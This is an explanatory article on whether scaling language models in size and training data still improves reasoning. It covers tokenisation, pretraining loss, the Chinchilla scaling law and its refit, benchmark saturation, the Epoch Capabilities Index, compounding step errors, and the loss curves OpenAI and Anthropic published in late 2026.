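# Does Scaling Alone Still Improve Reasoning in Language Models? Model Size, Data, Input Representation and Tools

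## What do scaling, reasoning and input representation mean?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. By adding one piece after another, it can answer questions, write code or work through a proof. Scaling means making the model larger and training it on more text, both of which take more computation. For several years this was the main way to improve models. Since late 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether scaling still improves reasoning, or whether the gains now come from further training by trial and error, writing out more intermediate steps, using outside tools, or changing the form in which the model receives a problem.

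The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about expectations. The AI news site Transformer covered the sceptics in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* and found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

### One word problem, from text to answer

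Here is a short problem. *A shop has 1250 bottles. It sells 386 and packs the rest into crates of 24. How many crates does it fill?* Solving it takes a subtraction (1250 − 386 = 864) and then a division that uses the result (864 ÷ 24 = 36), so the shop fills 36 crates.

A tokeniser, a fixed procedure that developers settle before training, first cuts the question into about thirty tokens, most of them whole words. One tokeniser may split the number 1250 into "125" and "0", and another may split it into four separate digits. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and for each index the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model therefore works from these vectors rather than from letters or quantities. The index of "125" does not mark it as smaller than "386", so the model has to learn anything it captures about size from the way the tokens occur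 in text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "24" can include the fact that 24 is the number of bottles per crate. A second operation transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again to get the next token.

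The numbers that determine what each layer does are the model's parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions, and "model size" means this count.

Input representation is the form in which a model receives a problem. The number of bottles could be written in digits, written in words ("twelve hundred and fifty") or shown in a photograph of a delivery note. A puzzle on a coloured grid could be given as an image or as rows of digits. Each form of the same problem sends different vectors into the model's first layer, and the model may succeed with one form and fail with another. Such a failure is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

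### Pretraining and its loss

A model's parameters start out random. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of text, its training data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and it grows with both the parameter count and the amount of text. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equated 10^27 FLOP with repeating the entire training run of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a million times, or with running an ordinary laptop for thirty million years.

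Developers follow progress through the pretraining loss, which they compute on text held out of training. For each token in that text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Nobody expects a loss of zero, which would mean predicting the text with certainty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes that the lowest reachable loss is unknown, since nobody knows how much of the text is unpredictable in principle.

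Loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text need no chain of reasoning. A lower loss may therefore reflect better arithmetic, better memory for place names, or both. Loss also depends on the test text and the tokeniser, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A tokeniser that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each prediction harder and raises the loss per token, even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested that laboratories may need to report bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the raw text. Choosing a common test text would still be a problem. OpenAI's published figures, for example, come from its own internal code.

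### After pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the bottle problem, it might well follow it with another word problem, as a school worksheet would.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next, and pretraining loss does not depend on it. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts (for example, by whether each one ends in 36), and the training algorithm makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

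RL strengthens, in large part, the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes before its answer. A model that has to give the number of crates immediately must do the subtraction and the division in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it first writes "1250 − 386 = 864", the next passes can use the 864 from the text. Pachocki concedes that loss does not capture this benefit, since chain of thought drastically raises ability without changing perplexity.

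Each new token of working requires another pass through the model, so longer working takes more computation. Inference compute is the total computation used to answer, and it grows with the length of the working, the number of attempts and the size of the model. The effect of size is one reason developers hesitate to sell their largest models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, listed Anthropic's prices at the time as $75 per million output tokens for the large Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Longer working can also improve accuracy. The research group Epoch AI collected scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a practice version of the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. The model solved 22% of the problems without extended thinking, 47% with a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens and 58% with 64,000. Quadrupling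 the budget therefore added 11 points, compared with 25 for the first 16,000 tokens.

A tool is an outside program that the model can call. Here the model could write one line of code, `(1250 - 386) // 24`, and a code interpreter would return 36. The model still has to work out which operations the story requires, but the interpreter does the arithmetic. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning.

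### How researchers measure reasoning

Reasoning here means reaching a correct answer through several steps that depend on one another. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles human thought. Dependence between steps matters because errors compound. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right and never corrects itself, it will solve a ten-step problem about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will solve the problem about 90% of the time. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore raise accuracy a lot on long problems while barely changing it on short ones.

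Researchers test reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known ways of scoring the answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems like the one about bottles. FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems, SWE-bench Verified contains tasks that involve repairing real software, and ARC-AGI contains abstract puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

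Any of these benchmarks can saturate, which happens when the best models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K but only 1% of the practice AIME. GSM8K left little room to measure further progress, yet by August 2025 GPT-5 solved 87% to 91% of the practice AIME, depending on how long it worked, and about a quarter of FrontierMath. Scores that level off near 100% therefore reflect the limit of the benchmark rather than of the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, finds that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

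The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

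expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. It therefore separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%.

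Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that overlapping results link models that never took the same test. The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores at the extremes carry little information. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, measured in human working time.

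Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can really capture capability. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Developers can also inflate their models' scores by training towards particular benchmarks. Still, the capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length across the models that METR had measured separately, so the index tracks something beyond the benchmarks it is built from.

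The more serious limitation for a dispute about scaling is that the ECI rates finished systems, so a rising index is evidence that models improved but does not identify the cause. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECI of about 136 without extended thinking and 139 with the largest thinking budget, on the same pretraining. AECI, the internal version that Anthropic uses, has the same limitation.

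### Three meanings of "plateau"

Talk of a plateau goes back to late 2024, when Bloomberg and The Information reported that large training runs had disappointed the leading companies. According to The Information, Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. SemiAnalysis disputed this, reporting that Anthropic's largest model at the time, Claude 3.5 Opus, had scaled as it should and that the company kept it in-house to generate training data for a smaller model. The two sides were often arguing about different claims, because "plateau" can mean at least three things.

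The claim that scaling has stopped working can mean that pretraining loss has stopped falling. Repeated measurements on the same text can show whether it has. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 both fall over time. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how close loss is to the lowest value it can reach. Pachocki predicts that near that point, smaller drops in loss will bring larger gains in ability.

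It can also mean that loss still falls while reasoning fails to improve. A proper test would compare models that differ only in pretraining, but outsiders rarely have access to such pairs. People often cite GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But the two companies' training methods differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Aggregate trends don't isolate pretraining either. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (those trained to write long chains of thought) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. Reasoning as a whole has clearly not stalled, but these trends don't show how much of even the slower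 rise came from size.

A plateau can also mean that reasoning still improves, but each gain requires far more resources than the last. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to size, data and compute, suggest roughly this pattern. A company may then stop enlarging its models even though larger ones would reason better. By You's estimate, a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 specialised chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all purposes, including serving its customers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This kind of plateau could end when new data centres open.

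LeCun's remark is about how far scaling can eventually lead, and it fits none of these meanings. It could be right even if loss and reasoning both keep improving for years.

### What "size and data alone" excludes

Scaling by size and data alone means using more parameters, more text of the same kind, and the compute that both require. The architecture, training method and tokeniser stay the same. This excludes reinforcement learning (RL), the long chains of thought that RL encourages, repeated attempts, tools and any change of input representation.

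It also excludes some less visible changes. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow lists several that improved the models of mid-2024: a final phase of training on better or longer texts, training on machine-written examples of following instructions, and tuning on human or AI judgements of which answer is better. By tmychow's estimate, those models were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better.

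Better pretraining algorithms also fall outside "scaling alone". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and credited many of the recent gains to algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If the pretraining loss of a company's models falls from one year to the next, size may therefore have had little to do with it.

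Credit is hardest to assign for gains that pretraining makes possible and later training brings out. Pachocki treats prompting and RL as ways of eliciting capabilities that the base model already has, and points out that GPT-4 could use chain of thought productively before OpenAI built reasoning models around that ability. On this view, pretraining deserves part of the credit for gains that appear after RL. Kaplan puts more weight on RL itself. Consistent with this, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The two positions are partly compatible, because RL of the kind described above can only reinforce attempts that succeed, and a stronger base model will succeed on harder problems.

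## What do scaling laws predict about reasoning?

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, and inferring reasoning ability from that loss takes further assumptions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of text and training compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling of any one of these factors lowers the loss by the same proportion. Further reductions of the same size therefore require larger and larger increases in scale, though the curve never goes completely flat.

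### The Chinchilla formula

Most later work starts from a version by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

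E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The middle term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Each of these two terms shrinks only as its own variable grows, so a developer who increases only N or only D soon gets little further reduction in loss.

The team tested its results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.0835. Its data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.1632. Adding E gives a loss of 1.937. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

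Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten raises compute a hundredfold. The size term falls to 0.0382 and the data term to 0.0856, which lowers the loss by 0.123, or about 6%, to 1.814. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

The drop is small relative to 1.937 because most of that loss is the floor E, which no model can remove. The hundredfold increase removes half of the 0.247 above the floor, and another hundredfold increase would remove about half of what is left, or 0.06. Any improvement in reasoning from scaling alone has to come from reducing this shrinking remainder.

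### What later work revised

The scaling-law constants that DeepMind fitted in 2022 are specific to the text, tokeniser and architecture it used then, so they can't predict the loss of a 2026 model.

The Chinchilla work corrected an earlier estimate by Kaplan and colleagues, who had calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule, which understated how well shorter runs could perform. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla performed better with a quarter as many parameters.

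The constants also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The DeepMind paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters a great deal when D is in the billions. The original team confirmed that its curve-fitting program had also stopped too early. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

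| Fit and model | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| Original, ten times both | 1.69 | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |
| Refit, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| Refit, ten times both | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

With the corrected constants, the hundredfold increase removes only 0.088, or 4% of the loss, because the estimated floor is higher. The original constants also implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, matching Chinchilla's training. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) put the uncertainty about how to split compute at more than forty times the published figure,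 but still supported the original main finding that model size and training text should grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with budget when a and b are nearly equal.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The 700-billion-parameter model in the worked example is more than forty times larger than any model in the original fit. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio of 20 is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than this ratio prescribes, if they can find it, because small models are cheaper to run.

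### Why loss might follow a power law

One explanation is that a model has fewer dimensions than tokens and concepts to represent. Each vector in the model has at most a few thousand dimensions (the model's width), but the vocabulary alone has more than fifty thousand tokens. The model can't give every token or concept its own direction, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which causes interference. When many vectors share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

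Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, built a small model that compresses data and reconstructs it. When they forced strong superposition, its loss fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, and converting the Chinchilla exponent from parameters to width gave 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted 1. By their estimate of how parameters grow with width, doubling the width requires nearly six times the parameters, which helps explain why loss falls slowly as models grow.

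The match is suggestive, but the toy model has none of the layers that process a sentence, and Liu and colleagues did not study how loss depends on the amount of text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, accepts the measurements as support for one interpretation of a model's output layer but finds that they do not identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also suggest that models with equal loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning, a difference the loss formula would not capture.

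### From loss to test scores

Chinchilla and Gopher show that loss and test scores can be only loosely related. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents. It also averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher. In high-school mathematics it scored 32% against Gopher's 24%, but in college mathematics it scored 32% against 37%, and it was slightly behind in formal logic. The subject tests are short, so gaps of a few points may be noise, but no one could have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve.

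Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason why downstream performance is hard to predict from scale. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct continuation, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the particular wrong answers. For example, a small model that gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1% gets the question right. A larger model that gives them 4% and 5% gets it wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability.

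One study measured how closely a model's result on each question tracked its training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the right answer was compared with the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The comparison with wrong options is specific to multiple choice, so it doesn't explain irregular results on problems where the model writes its own answer, as in most hard mathematics tests.

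How bad the problem is depends on what else varies between the models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites one analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. It cites another in which loss tracked capability closely as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when the architecture and tokeniser changed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to exceptions in which models with identical loss had substantially different task scores, and to translation, where quality can get worse while loss improves. But the pattern can be quite regular in a controlled series of models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute.

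### What a given amount of compute can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how pretraining compute relates to models' performance after all further training, without using loss. Their data covered about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, from models released between 2022 and March 2026. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which they treat as the attainable accuracy. This accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising and then leveling off.

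The table gives their estimates for 10^24 FLOP, a little under twice Chinchilla's budget. The last column describes how well the curve they fitted to one period's models predicted the performance of the next period's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| BBH | A mix of difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
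| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest tier of competition mathematics | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR | Deductions from short stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, better training recipes did little to raise the scores models could reach with a given amount of compute, but in mathematics, newer models kept passing the old limit. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, MATH and IFEval are the two tests where models write their own answers instead of choosing an option, so part of the difference may come from models being able to write out their working.

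The same split between mathematics and broad knowledge appears when model size is held fixed. Among the earliest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model was 3% on MATH Level 5 and 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among the latest, it was 94% and 52%. (The 94% is higher than the table's 53.9% because it is for a fixed size rather than fixed compute, and covers only the newest models.) Small models can now score close to the maximum on this mathematics test, while larger models are still clearly ahead on broad knowledge. Because the mathematics scores are so near the maximum, they can't show how much larger models would help on harder problems, so they are weak evidence that scaling has stopped improving reasoning.

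Leaked test questions could also raise mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing 90 models' results on the 2025 AIME with their results on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The study is observational, and compute explains less than the smooth curves suggest. The team checked what share of new models fell below the predicted limit. The average error in that share was 2.2 percentage points when the formula included compute and 3.6 points when it used a single constant for each benchmark. Base models' scores, measured before further training, were also erratic, and models with more compute sometimes scored lower. On this evidence, pretraining compute predicts what a model can reach after further training better than what it can do before it.

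### Small gains per step and long chains

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the compounding of errors to argue that scaling may be worth more than short tests suggest. With an independent probability p of getting each step right, a model completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem falls to one half after six or seven steps. At 99% accuracy this takes about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. The move from 99% to 99.9% would look like a plateau on a test of single steps, even though the model can now handle problems ten times as long.

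The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how much compute is needed to reduce errors. For p near 1, the chain length H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a tenfold longer chain requires a tenfold lower error rate. If, for illustration, the error rate fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, the hundredfold increase in compute from the worked example would halve the error rate and double the chain length.

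The formula also assumes that errors are independent, that p stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a deliberately easy task that didn't require planning or recalling facts from training. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

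Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, and larger models stayed accurate for longer. But the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without writing out its working. At a constant 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong totals they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Errors are therefore not independent, because a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, got worse when it was full of them.

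Letting the model think did fix this problem. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever their earlier answers had been. Thinking also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, failed beyond about six without written working, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed more than 100. GPT-5, new at the time, reached 2,176. So the step-accuracy argument works best for models that use long chains of thought, a method separate from scaling size and data. The argument also covers only carrying out a plan, while most reasoning problems require the model to find one.

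### How larger models cope with longer problems

Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns to size, but they tested at most four sizes from any one family. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured those returns more closely and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The problems had between 2 and 500 elements, with 100 problems of each size.

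Success fell roughly exponentially with problem size n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p0 is the success rate on the smallest imaginable problem, and p∞ is the rate on extremely long ones, which can be above zero because of guessing. The decay scale ν measures capability, since a model with a larger ν can handle longer problems. For addition, ν rose from 26.4 in the smallest model to 363.5 in the largest. A constant error rate would produce an exponential decline, so this is consistent with the finding that thinking prevents earlier errors from causing later ones. Under this interpretation, the error rate per added number fell from about 4% in the smallest model to 0.3% in the largest.

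In the statistical model, ν grew as a power of the number of parameters. For addition, the exponent was 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by 1.61. Laber and colleagues call this diminishing returns, since each extra parameter adds less to ν than the one before. The exponent is still much larger than the one for model size in the Chinchilla formula, which is about 0.34. On this task at least, larger models improved faster than one would expect from the loss formula alone.

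Results on the other tasks are less encouraging. The researchers fitted two versions of the model, one with the same p∞ for all sizes and one that let p∞ vary between sizes. The table shows whichever version predicted held-out results better, at the recommended sampling setting.

| Task | Exponent | 95% credible interval | Effect of doubling the parameters on ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.85 | × 1.61 |
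| Finding an item | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.86 | × 1.43 |
| Even or odd | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 | × 1.19 |
| Matching brackets | 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.30 | × 1.05 |

For the last two tasks, the data are compatible with no benefit from size. On long bracket problems, the larger models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the smaller ones often gave no answer and scored near zero. In the version with a shared p∞, some of that difference counts as capability, and the exponent for brackets is 0.69.

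Larger models did not reach their answers in fewer tokens. Among correct solutions, length grew with problem size in much the same way for all five models. On the item-finding task, doubling the list made the answer 1.43 to 1.48 times longer, and the estimated effect of model size on length was close to zero. Laber and colleagues suggest that this is because an algorithm needs a certain number of operations whatever the model's size, and because training rewards correct answers without explicitly rewarding short ones. The choice of models may also matter. All five were trained on R1's solutions, which could have given them similar answer lengths, and the largest was built on Meta's Llama while the other four were built on Qwen. Each token takes more compute to produce in a larger model, so an answer of the same length takes more compute too.

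## Did reasoning stall when models were made bigger?

Reports in late 2024 that scaling had stalled are hard to interpret, because a company may withhold a large model that works if it costs too much to run. Understanding AI described the signs of a stall that December. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website. Google had not released a large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced a year earlier, and Bloomberg reported that the next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. OpenAI's Orion had also been disappointing, so all three leading companies seemed to have trouble with their largest models.

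The labs' smaller models were doing well. Google said that the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra, and later that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, which denied that Claude 3.5 Opus had disappointed, reported that Anthropic used Opus to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers.

Understanding AI suggested that both accounts could be true, since a large model might be good enough to teach a smaller one without being good enough to sell at several times the price. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for the strongest version of o1, its first full reasoning model, so it knew some customers would pay for a clear improvement. It didn't sell Orion on the same terms, which suggests the gain was modest. But this is an inference from a business decision, and it provides little evidence about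 reasoning in particular.

### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 as tests of size

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, and the reception was poor. That summer, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4. According to Transformer, xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Neither model is a clean test of scale, because a larger model may be no better than its rivals if its training recipe is worse. Some observers think xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements its rivals had made, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Grok 4's training compute is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

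A rival explanation for the lack of bigger models is that companies didn't have enough chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times larger would need some 800,000 H100s for about as long. By one estimate, OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to serve customers, which would leave the equivalent of 280,000 of its roughly 500,000 chips for research and training. Even a 10^27 FLOP run, which Josh You says would need at least 200,000 chips, would have taken up more than two thirds of those for months.

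The earlier pace was also hard to keep up. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. RL offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that scaling up pretraining would become worthwhile again once RL's returns fell to the same level. If he is right, larger models were absent in 2025 because RL was a cheaper way to improve models, and larger models might still have reasoned better.

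### The two loss curves

Outsiders had little data to test these explanations until late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, alongside a proposal by Jakub Pachocki that companies agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, lists values from both companies' charts and scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's own benchmarks.

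| Model | Date | Loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
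| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
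| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared directly. If they could, Claude 1 from 2023 would be far ahead of anything OpenAI has built. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test text as a fixed snapshot of its own code, and the companies use different tokenisers. Losses can be compared across companies if both use the same text and tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft made such a comparison, with OpenAI's permission, for its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

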